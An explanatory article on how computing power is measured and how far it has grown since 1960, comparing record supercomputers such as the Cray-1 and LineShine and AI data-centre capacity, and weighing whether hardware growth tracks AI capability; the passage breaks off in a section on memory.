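# Growth in computing power since 1960 and whether it tracks gains in machine capability

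## What does "computing power" measure?

Computing power is how much calculation a computer, or a collection of computers, can do. It has grown exponentially since the first commercial machines, as savings do under compound interest. People often say that computers are a trillion times more powerful than in 1960 and a billion times more powerful than in 1976, the year of the Cray-1 supercomputer. They tend to infer that computers should be comparably more able at chess, at predicting the weather, and perhaps at thinking in general.

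Forecasters of AI want to know whether growth in computing power predicts growth in machine capability. Hardware improves along fairly smooth curves that can be extended a few years ahead, but there is no agreed curve for intelligence. A dependable link between the two would make capability much easier to predict. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI estimated, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The post *On AI and Compute* says its writer at first took this as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, still attributes most AI progress to scale. By contrast, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) observes that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not made anyone ten billion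 times happier, and that its effects on society have been gradual. Weighing these views first requires defining "computing power", which has several meanings.

### Operations, speeds and precision

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. "Floating-point" refers to the storage format, a string of digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point, much like scientific notation. A number of FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a speed. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but press reports often write "flops" for both. Each prefix is a thousand times the one before: mega (a million), giga (a billion), tera (a trillion), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). One exaflop/s is therefore a trillion times one megaflop/s. AI researchers sometimes count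 work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done at one petaflop/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Records for older machines often give speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead of FLOP/s. An instruction is a single step of a program, such as fetching a number or comparing two numbers, and some instructions take far longer than others. A MIPS figure therefore depends on the mix of instructions in the program, and no fixed factor converts it into FLOP/s.

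A computer's speed can also be either theoretical or measured. Peak performance is the rate a machine could reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Real programs fall short of it because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. The LINPACK benchmark measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, has used LINPACK results since June 1993, according to *Supercomputers* (2014), a history by the engineer Gordon Bell. There is no such list for 1960 or 1976, so comparisons that go back that far have to mix kinds of measurement.

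Peak speed and LINPACK can rank machines differently. In the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine leads with 2.198 exaflop/s on LINPACK, about 80% of its peak of 2.736. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher peak, 2.821, but reaches only 1.809 on LINPACK. LINPACK is also a relatively easy test. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to scientific simulations that repeatedly fetch scattered data from memory, LineShine again ranks first but reaches only 0.022 exaflop/s, less than 1% of its peak.

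Measured computing power also depends on precision, the fixed number of binary digits, or bits, used to store each number. Supercomputing traditionally uses 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. The 32-bit format, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses as its standard, gives about 7 digits, and 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. Many physical simulations need the longer formats because rounding errors can accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, work well with 16-, 8- and sometimes 4-bit numbers.

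Lux, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026, shows how much a machine's stated speed depends on numerical precision. Its speed is 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits, 20 exaflop/s at 8 bits and 40 exaflop/s at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). On LINPACK it reached 221 petaflop/s, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Comparing Lux's 4-bit speed with LineShine's LINPACK score would make the 14th machine on the list look 18 times faster than the first. When Epoch AI compares AI chips, it corrects for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. By that measure, Lux's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are equal, and its 4-bit speed is about eight times its 64-bit speed instead of 126 times.

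### Five quantities with one name

Even with the units settled, people use "computing power" for at least five different things. Headlines are mostly about one of these, the speed of the fastest single machine. That speed depends on both engineering and the buyer's budget, because twice as many processors give twice the peak speed with no technical progress. Bell estimates that between 1983 and 2013 the number of processing nodes in the largest machines grew 50,000-fold, while the clock speed of microprocessors grew 1,000-fold. Some of the extra processors came from packing more of them onto each chip, and some from buying more chips.

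Measures of hardware efficiency, such as computing per dollar, adjust for the size of the machine. Computing per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its price, usually corrected for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, a recent Nvidia AI chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A fixed budget therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

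Computing per watt is speed divided by power consumption. Since a watt is one joule per second, FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule. El Capitan is slower than LineShine but does 61 billion operations per joule, compared with LineShine's 52 billion. Any ambiguity in the speed measurement carries over to these figures. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. That is about 23 times El Capitan's figure, but it is a 16-bit peak for one chip, while El Capitan's is a 64-bit LINPACK result for a whole installation.

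The world's total stock of computing power is the sum over all machines, and nobody counts all of it. Epoch AI measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million. By November 2026 the largest known AI data centres alone held 15.8 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The stock and the yearly additions to it can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024.

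The stock of computing power can grow quickly while the fastest listed machine stays the same. Between June and November 2026 the top ten of the TOP500 did not change, and the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflop/s, because new hardware was going into AI data centres instead (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The growth rate for the fastest machine therefore depends heavily on whether a data centre counts as a machine, which is a matter of taste.

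The fifth quantity is the number of operations spent on one task, such as choosing a chess move, producing a weather forecast or training an AI model. Training adjusts a model to its data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. LineShine would need about seven years to perform that many operations at its LINPACK speed, or about two years at the 7.92 exaflop/s it reaches in mixed precision, where a program does much of its arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits. Operations per task bear most directly on what a program can do, because a program benefits only from the computing power it uses.

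### Doublings and orders of magnitude

Growth rates are commonly stated as the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year, its doubling time, or the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten, each about 3.3 doublings) it gains per year. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in years is log 2 / log *g*. It is easy to make mistakes when converting between these measures. Bell describes the growth of supercomputers up to the early 1990s as roughly 40% a year or a hundredfold per decade, but 40% a year compounds to only 29-fold over ten years, and a hundredfold increase requires 58% a year.

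Here are recent rates for the five quantities. The first row compares LineShine's LINPACK score with that of Fugaku, the Japanese machine ranked first in TOP500 (2020). The first row and the last column are calculated from other figures.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine on the TOP500, 2020–2026 | 1.3× | 2.6 years | 8.6 years | TOP500 |
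| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per watt | 1.4× | 2 years | 6.8 years | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI computing, in 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | Epoch AI |

Several of these figures are estimates with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. But the gaps between the rows are much too large for these margins to explain. Over a decade, growth of 1.3× a year would come to about 14-fold, and 5× a year to nearly ten-million-fold.

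The two popular claims imply the same growth rate, around 52% a year, counted from different starting dates. A trillionfold increase is twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings, which over the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 is one doubling every 20 months. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which over the 50 years from 1976 to 2026 is also one every 20 months.

Useful output can grow at yet another rate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models on multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

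### Log-linear relations and power laws

In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase in a program's computing, *C*, adds the same amount to its score: score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*. In a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the result by the same factor: result = *k* × *C*^α. When the exponent α is 1, the result is directly proportional to computing. The numbers below are invented, and the third column follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

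| Computing | Log-linear (adds 10) | Power law (doubles) | Strict proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 | 500 |
| 100 | 70 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 400 | 50,000 |

After a trillionfold increase in computing, or twelve tenfold steps, the log-linear score would be 170, the power-law score about 200,000 and the proportional score 50 trillion. All three programs improve with every step, so the statement that "more computing gives better results" doesn't show which of them is typical. The popular inference requires something close to the proportional case. The scale of the score also matters. Chess ratings, for instance, express only differences between players, so "twice the rating" has no meaning.

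When computing grows exponentially and the relation is log-linear, the score climbs by a constant amount each year. Something like this is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and over the longer period since 2020 training compute at the frontier has multiplied by about five each year. Methods improved too, so the 14 points are not the yield of the computing alone. (Some writers, Epoch AI among them, also call a trend "log-linear" when a quantity grows exponentially over time, which is a different matter.)

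### What Moore's law claims

People often describe Moore's law as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. Princeton CITP states it that way, and OpenAI's 2018 comparison used the same period. Gordon Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on one chip makes each of them cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

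Moore extrapolated his original forecast from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 he slowed it to a doubling every two years. Engineers now state Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The 1965 paper mentions speed as a side benefit, noting that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area. WikiChip notes that people have often misread the law as being about processor performance and clock frequency.

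If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. The fastest supercomputers, according to Bell, doubled in speed every year after 1993, or about a thousandfold per decade, partly because each machine held more and more processors. If component counts had doubled every year from 1960 to 1975 and every two years from then until 2026, they would have doubled about 40 times, which is roughly a trillionfold increase. That increase in components could easily be confused with an increase in computer speed.

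## Has computing power grown a trillionfold since 1960?

The claim is roughly true of the fastest machines. The record holder of 2026 does about two to nine trillion times as many operations per second as the record holders of the early 1960s, depending on the choice of older machine and what counts as an operation. But several versions of the claim circulate, covering different years and measuring different things.

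### Versions of the claim

One widely shared version of the claim is a 2015 infographic by Experts Exchange, a question-and-answer site for technology workers. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Trillion-Fold Increase in Computing Power* presents it as an increase in computing performance from 1956 to 2015, without naming the machines compared. Figures in Bell's history of supercomputers roughly support the claim if it refers to the fastest machines of each date. In 1956 IBM set out to build Stretch, which was to run at close to a million operations per second, more than 100 times as fast as existing computers, so those computers managed around 10,000. Titan, an American supercomputer of 2012, reached 17.6 petaflop/s, about 1.8 trillion times as much.

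The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives a far larger number, a 75-quadrillion-fold increase since 1939 in calculations per second per dollar, corrected for inflation (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months if the count stops in 2024. A trillionfold increase since 1960 implies a doubling every 20 months, so most of the difference between the two totals comes from Kurzweil's earlier start.

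The most careful estimate is by the economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). To measure how much cheaper calculation had become since people did it by hand, he estimated how fast clerks, mechanical calculators and electronic computers could each perform a standard set of operations, and what those operations cost. He found that computing had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. He also found that growth sped up sharply around the Second World War and remained much faster afterwards.

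Nordhaus's range supports a trillionfold improvement in the cost of computing over about a century and a half. It does not measure how much faster computers have become since 1960.

### The record machines

The speed claim needs a series of record machines. In the table below, the figures from the CDC 6600 to Titan come from Bell. Those for Fugaku and LineShine match TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and El Capitan's is the score in insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), which the machine later raised to 1.809. The first three rows use commonly quoted ratings. (Bell's timeline calls the machine of 2008 a BlueGene, but the IBM computer that first passed one petaflop/s that year was Roadrunner.)

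| Year | Machine | Speed | What the figure counts | Processors or cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | IBM 7090 | 229,000 per second | Additions | 1 |
| 1960 | Univac LARC | 250,000 per second | Additions | 1 |
| 1961 | IBM Stretch | 1.2 million per second | Instructions | 1 |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 0.48 megaflop/s | FLOP | 1 |
| 1976 | Cray-1 | 26 megaflop/s | FLOP | 1 |
| 1993 | Thinking Machines CM-5 | 60 gigaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 1,024 |
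| 1997 | ASCI Red | 1 teraflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 9,100 |
| 2008 | IBM Roadrunner | 1.1 petaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 122,000 |
| 2012 | Titan | 17.6 petaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 560,000 |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 442 petaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 7.6 million |
| 2024 | El Capitan | 1.742 exaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 11 million |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | FLOP, LINPACK | 13.8 million |

Dividing LineShine's 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second by Stretch's 1.2 million instructions per second gives about 1.8 trillion. That is 41 doublings in 65 years, or one every 19 months.

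This comparison can mislead because it divides floating-point operations by instructions, and many of Stretch's instructions did no arithmetic. In the table, the CDC 6600 appears less than half as fast as Stretch, yet the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) describes the 6600 as an order-of-magnitude jump in computing capability. If one in four of Stretch's instructions had been a floating-point operation, Stretch would have managed 300,000 FLOP/s, and LineShine would be about 7 trillion times as fast.

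Even speeds that count only arithmetic vary. IBM's 7090 could do 229,000 additions per second but only 39,500 multiplications, so its speed depended on the mix. Bell's figures for the 6600 differ by a factor of two. His timeline gives it 0.48 megaflop/s, which makes LineShine 4.6 trillion times faster. Elsewhere he rates the Cray T90 of 1995, at 60 gigaflop/s, as about 64,000 times faster than the 6600, which implies nearly one megaflop/s for the 6600.

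These errors make the growth look too small or leave it uncertain by a small factor. LINPACK makes it look too large, because the benchmark suits modern machines unusually well. LineShine's score on HPCG, which depends heavily on memory, is only 18 billion times Stretch's instruction rate. Nobody ran HPCG on Stretch, but even if it had managed just 100,000 useful operations per second on such a program, the gain would be 220 billionfold, well short of a trillionfold. Arithmetic has sped up far more than memory since 1961, so programs limited mainly by memory speed have gained less than the headline figure.

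Differences in numerical precision, at least, have little effect on this comparison. The CDC 6600 used 60-bit numbers, close to the 64-bit accuracy that the LINPACK benchmark requires of newer machines.

The answer also depends on which computers are compared. According to the National Research Council, computers produced in volume in the early 1950s differed in speed by less than a factor of ten, but by the late 1950s the fastest computers were a thousand to ten thousand times as powerful as the smallest models selling in large numbers. Starting from an ordinary office computer of 1960, rather than the fastest machine of that year, and ending with a supercomputer of 2026 can therefore inflate the growth by three or four orders of magnitude. The trillionfold figure is sound only when comparing the fastest computers of each date on dense linear algebra, and only to within about a factor of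 ten.

### Where the trillion came from

The clock, a regular pulse that times a processor's steps, is what people usually have in mind when they speak of a "faster" computer. It explains surprisingly little of the growth. The CDC 6600 ran at 10 MHz (ten million ticks per second) and, at 0.48 megaflop/s, completed one floating-point operation about every 21 ticks. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 GHz, which is 155 times as fast. It has 13.79 million cores, each a processor in its own right, and on LINPACK each core completes about 103 operations per tick, some 2,100 times as many as the 6600. Multiplying the three factors gives

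155 × 13.8 million × 2,100 ≈ 4.6 trillion.

Faster clocks thus account for a little over two of the nearly thirteen orders of magnitude. The rest came from doing more operations at once, both within each core and across millions of cores. Smaller transistors made both possible, since a core that does 103 operations per clock cycle needs a great many transistors.

Until the early 1990s, designers mostly improved the individual processor. The 6600 kept its wires short by packing 600,000 transistors so tightly that it needed Freon refrigeration. It had ten units for arithmetic and logic that could work at the same time. Its 1969 successor, the CDC 7600, was more than five times as fast, partly because of its 36 MHz clock and partly because of pipelining, in which a processor begins the next operation before it has finished the last. Vector processors such as the Cray-1 then applied a single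 instruction to a whole list of numbers.

By the end of this period, clock speeds had risen about 50-fold, from 10 to 500 MHz, and the T90 had 32 processors sharing one memory. Bell rates the T90 as about 64,000 times as fast as the 6600, so each processor must also have done about 40 times as much work per clock cycle.

A single shared memory can serve only a limited number of processors, so designers turned to connecting thousands of separate computers, each with its own memory, and dividing the problem among them. Cheap microprocessors made this attractive. Bell estimates that eight to ten of them equalled one vector processor, but a laboratory could buy them by the thousand. Programmers had to develop new algorithms and software for these machines, which took more than a decade.

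Growth in records then sped up, from about 50% a year between the 6600 and the CM-5 to about 92% a year between the CM-5 in 1993 and Roadrunner in 2008. The later rate is close to the annual doubling that Bell describes. He estimates that clock speeds were now growing by 26% a year and the number of computing nodes by 43%, which compound to 80%.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Clock speeds could rise for so long because of a relation that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move for each volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by *k*, and the smaller transistor can switch *k* times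 as fast. The power per transistor then changes by

(1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*².

Since *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With *k* at about 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors running 40% faster, with no increase in power.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Below a certain voltage, a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current even when idle, so engineers could not keep lowering *V*. With *V* fixed, power per transistor no longer falls, and a chip with twice as many transistors at a 40% faster clock produces twice the heat. Chipmakers kept clock speeds roughly constant and used the extra transistors for more cores. Bell's range for microprocessors tops out at 5 GHz, and LineShine runs at less than a third of that.

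Supercomputer builders could keep adding processors, so the slowdown reached their machines a few years later. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* says the TOP500's growth began to slow in 2008 and attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling.

Accelerators made up for part of the loss. These chips, mostly descended from graphics processors (GPUs), have large numbers of simple arithmetic units and use less circuitry for selecting the next instruction. They do more arithmetic per watt, as long as the program applies the same operation to a lot of data. Titan topped the list in 2012 using accelerators, and by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 291 of the 500 listed machines had them. LineShine, which uses only general-purpose processors, draws 42.2 megawatts, compared with 29.7 for the somewhat slower El Capitan.

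Buyers have also been spending more. Stretch was a $10 million project, somewhat over $100 million in today's prices, while the contract for El Capitan was worth about $600 million. That fivefold or sixfold increase is small compared with a trillionfold gain, but higher spending matters more over short periods, when the hardware itself may improve by no more than five or six times.

### Has growth slowed?

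Transistors are shrinking more slowly than they once did. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argue that miniaturisation is approaching its limits and that further gains will have to come from software, algorithms and specialised hardware. Intel had long introduced a new generation of transistors about every two years, but its 10-nanometre generation came in 2019, five years after its 14-nanometre one.

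Growth in the speed of the record machines has slowed too, from about 92% a year between 1993 and 2008 to 65% between 2008 and 2020 and 31% between 2020 and 2026. The last figure may be too low, because TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit a score. In November 2025 insideHPC noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems (capable of about one exaflop/s or more) but no longer took part. LineShine was unlisted until it appeared in first place. An unreported faster machine could change the 2020–2026 rate considerably, but it would hardly affect the 65-year total.

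The trend looks different for AI chips. Rahman calculates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that their speed in 16-bit operations has grown by 36% a year. An older comparison by Epoch AI found that computing per dollar doubled in 2.3 years for GPUs at 16 bits and in nearly three years for the leading GPUs. Epoch's newer estimate of the doubling time for AI chips is shorter, at 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, a gain of just under 50% a year. That is roughly the same pace as Epoch's newer estimate and close to the long-run rate behind the trillionfold claim.

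This fits what Leiserson and colleagues expected of specialised hardware. Rahman attributes the improvement to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs made for AI workloads. Those designs excel at multiplying large tables of low-precision numbers, but programs that need something else benefit much less. Prices also depend on the market. Most AI spending goes to Nvidia, and Epoch AI notes that because of Nvidia's relatively high margins, some of its chips offer less performance per dollar than rivals' custom designs.

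### The TOP500 in November 2026

The top ten is unchanged in the latest TOP500 list, which has only 27 new systems, the fewest in any edition since the project began in 1993 (TOP500, 2026). A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. There was more movement lower down, where the score of the machine in 50th place rose by 12% in six months and the score needed to get onto the list rose by 7%, according to Tom's Hardware.

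TOP500's organisers conclude that growth has shifted towards "AI factories", and they do not blame slower technological progress. ITPro reports that memory and other components have become hard to get because hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are buying so much of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

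That is probably right about 2026, but the AI boom can't be the whole explanation, because TOP500 was already describing a flattening growth curve and a record low in new entries in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Over the next six years, the combined speed of the listed machines still rose eightfold, from 2.43 to 19.57 exaflop/s, or about 42% a year. In the latest half-year it rose 4.4%, which is only 9% a year. Competition for chips seems to have made an existing slowdown much worse.

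### The capacity of AI data centres

The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's latest count is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1.019 million, for a total of about 2.5 million. A slightly earlier ITPro report gives 2,120,369 for the two largest sites. This must be their combined total, though the wording could also mean each site, since Epoch AI's count at the time was 1.112 million for Colossus 2 and 1.019 million for Abilene.

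The latest total in this unit for all the sites Epoch AI tracks is 15.8 million, which ITPro reported for 96 sites. The list has since grown to 99 sites, and their combined power capacity, excluding cooling, has grown from 15.1 to 15.7 gigawatts. The list is still far from complete. In September, the sites then on it held about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

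Converting these numbers to FLOP/s doesn't make them directly comparable with the TOP500. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1,979 teraflop/s, so Colossus 2 would come to about 2,900 exaflop/s, more than 1,300 times LineShine's score. But the H100 figure is a manufacturer's peak for 8-bit numbers, while LineShine's is a measured speed on a 64-bit problem.

No standard factor converts a machine's speed on ordinary LINPACK into its speed at lower precision, because the ratio varies widely between machines. On HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision variant of LINPACK, LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast as on the ordinary version, El Capitan 9.2 times, and SoftBank's CHIE-4 24.4 times. Colossus 2, a data centre full of AI chips, might gain even more, but no one has published a LINPACK score for it. A data centre also isn't necessarily one computer, since its owner can divide it among many unrelated jobs.

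Electric power is a fairer comparison, because a watt is the same in both places. Together, the five fastest machines on the TOP500 draw about 151 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, more than eight times as much. Such estimates can be well off. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Data centres also typically use only 60–80% of their capacity, but even at 60%, Colossus 2 would draw about five times as much power as the five supercomputers combined.

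## How does a machine of 2026 compare with the Cray-1?

LineShine does nearly 14 billion times as many operations per second as the Cray-1 could at its best, so the popular claim of a billionfold gain in speed is out of date. A billion Cray-1s would reach 160 petaflop/s. By November 2025, the oil company ExxonMobil owned a machine that reached 164 petaflop/s and ranked only 15th in the world, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). The gain is still less than a billionfold per watt, per dollar and in memory size, and memory chips have hardly become faster.

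### The machine

Seymour Cray designed the Cray-1 after leaving Control Data, where he had built the CDC 6600 and 7600. Los Alamos National Laboratory received one in 1976, and the design remained the world's fastest computer until 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. The machine weighed 10,500 pounds (4.8 tonnes) and stood in twelve wedge-shaped columns that formed three-quarters of a circle. The round shape kept the wires short, which mattered because a signal took about a nanosecond to cross one circuit board and each clock cycle, at 80 MHz, lasted only 12.5 nanoseconds. A padded bench around the base hid the power supplies. Freon cooled the machine, which drew about 115 kilowatts.

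Most of the Cray-1's speed came from vector processing. To add two lists of 64 numbers, an ordinary processor repeats a set of instructions for every pair, while the Cray-1 needed only one add instruction. Its adder took six clock cycles to produce a sum, but it was pipelined to accept a new pair every cycle, so all 64 sums took about 70 cycles instead of 384.

Control Data's earlier vector machine, the STAR-100, read each list of numbers from main memory and wrote each result back. Starting an operation took so long that vector instructions were faster than ordinary ones only for lists of about 100 numbers or more. The Cray-1 had eight vector registers, small and very fast stores that held 64 numbers each, and its vector instructions were faster for lists of just two to four. It could also send results from the multiplier straight to the adder, a technique called chaining. With both units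 working, it produced two results per clock tick, or 160 million per second. Bell adds that the Cray-1 was faster than the CDC 7600 even at ordinary arithmetic on one number at a time, where the STAR was slower than its predecessors.

### How fast was the Cray-1?

Published speeds for the Cray-1 range from about 1 to 250 megaflop/s, mostly because they come from running different programs. Bell's timeline lists 26 megaflop/s, though his text gives a peak of over 160. The figure of 26 probably comes from an early form of LINPACK, since *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists almost the same speed for the Cray-1S, a later version of the machine.

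Dongarra's report gives the Cray-1S three speeds:

- 27 megaflop/s for solving 100 equations with a standard Fortran program, in which testers could not change even the comments.
- 110 megaflop/s for solving 1,000 equations by any method the testers liked, as long as the answer was accurate enough.
- 160 megaflop/s as the theoretical peak, which comes from a calculation on paper and which he compares to a "speed of light" for the machine.

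The first test is too small for a vector machine to reach its full speed. The second has a million coefficients, which would have nearly filled the largest memory available on the original Cray-1.

*How much faster are computers today?* (Friedel, 2026), an article by a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, gives a figure of 130 megaflop/s for the Cray-1. This is close to the 138 megaflop/s that early independent tests found the machine could sustain. Those tests also found short bursts of 250, above the machine's peak of 160 as usually defined. That definition counts only additions and multiplications, but the Cray-1 had a third floating-point unit, which calculated reciprocals for use in division. With all three units busy, it could produce 240 million results per second.

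Much scientific code ran far more slowly. The Livermore Loops are 24 short calculations taken from programs at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The Cray-1 averaged 11.9 megaflop/s on them, with a high of 82.1 and a low of 1.2, according to Roy Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*. Longbottom tested computers for the British government for three decades and ran trials of the Cray-1 himself.

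The size of the gain depends considerably on which speeds are compared. Dividing LineShine's LINPACK score by the Cray-1's theoretical peak of 160 megaflop/s gives 13.7 billion, the usual answer, but this slightly understates the gain because it compares a measured speed with a theoretical one. Comparing the two machines' theoretical peaks gives 17 billion. Using the Cray-1's 110 megaflop/s result gives 20 billion, and this result is the closest match to a modern LINPACK run because its rules also allowed tuning. Dividing by 27 megaflop/s gives 81 billion, but that compares a tuned program on an enormous problem with an untuned one on a tiny problem.

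### Other measures of the gain

The table below uses the Cray-1's peak speed and the LINPACK results in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The memory cycle is the minimum time between accesses to a bank of memory, and its modern value is typical of today's memory chips.

| Measure | Cray-1 | Recent machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 160 megaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s (LineShine) | 13.7 billion |
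| Clock | 80 MHz | 1.55 GHz (LineShine) | 19 |
| Speed per watt | 1,400 FLOP/s | 52 billion FLOP/s (LineShine) | 37 million |
| Speed per dollar, after inflation | 4 FLOP/s | 3 billion FLOP/s (El Capitan) | 750 million |
| Memory size | 8.4 megabytes | 5.4 petabytes (El Capitan) | About 700 million |
| Memory cycle | 50 nanoseconds | About 50 nanoseconds | About 1 |

As in the comparison with the CDC 6600, the clock accounts for very little of the gain in speed. Most of it comes from LineShine's millions of cores, each of which does about 51 times as many operations per tick as the Cray-1 did:

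19.4 × 13.8 million × 51 ≈ 13.7 billion.

Part of the factor of 51 comes from vector instructions, which the Cray-1 also used. Modern processors have enough circuitry to work on several numbers of a list at once, while each of the Cray-1's units started one per tick.

LineShine is 13.7 billion times as fast as the Cray-1, which works out to one doubling every 18 months over 50 years. Part of that gain comes from using 367 times as much power, 42.22 megawatts instead of 115 kilowatts. Speed per watt has grown about 37 million times, doubling about every two years. The efficiency gain is similar for Germany's JUPITER Booster, which Tom's Hardware describes as the most energy-efficient exascale machine. It does 63 billion operations per joule, about 46 million times the Cray-1's figure. At the Cray-1's efficiency, LineShine would need about 1,600 terawatts, hundreds of times the electricity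 the whole world generates.

The gain per dollar is less certain because it also depends on the machines' prices. A Cray-1 sold for $7.9 million in 1977, or about $40 million in 2023 prices. El Capitan cost about 15 times as much, at roughly $600 million, which Friedel gives as typical of the US Department of Energy's supercomputers. El Capitan is 11.3 billion times as fast, so a dollar buys about 750 million times as much speed. Bell gives a range of $5–8 million for the Cray-1, and the lower price would reduce the gain to about 470 million. Using the $7.9 million price without correcting for inflation would reduce it to about 150 million.

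Electricity also adds more to the total cost than it used to. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate implied by Friedel's hourly figure, five years of power would cost about $260 million for El Capitan and about $1 million for a Cray-1. Adding these sums to the purchase prices lowers the gain per dollar from 750 million-fold to about 535 million-fold. The claim of a billionfold gain per dollar is therefore roughly right, though somewhat high.

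### Memory and the HPCG benchmark

El Capitan has about 700 million times as much memory as the Cray-1 and is 11.3 billion times as fast, so it has only about a sixteenth as much memory for each operation it can do per second.

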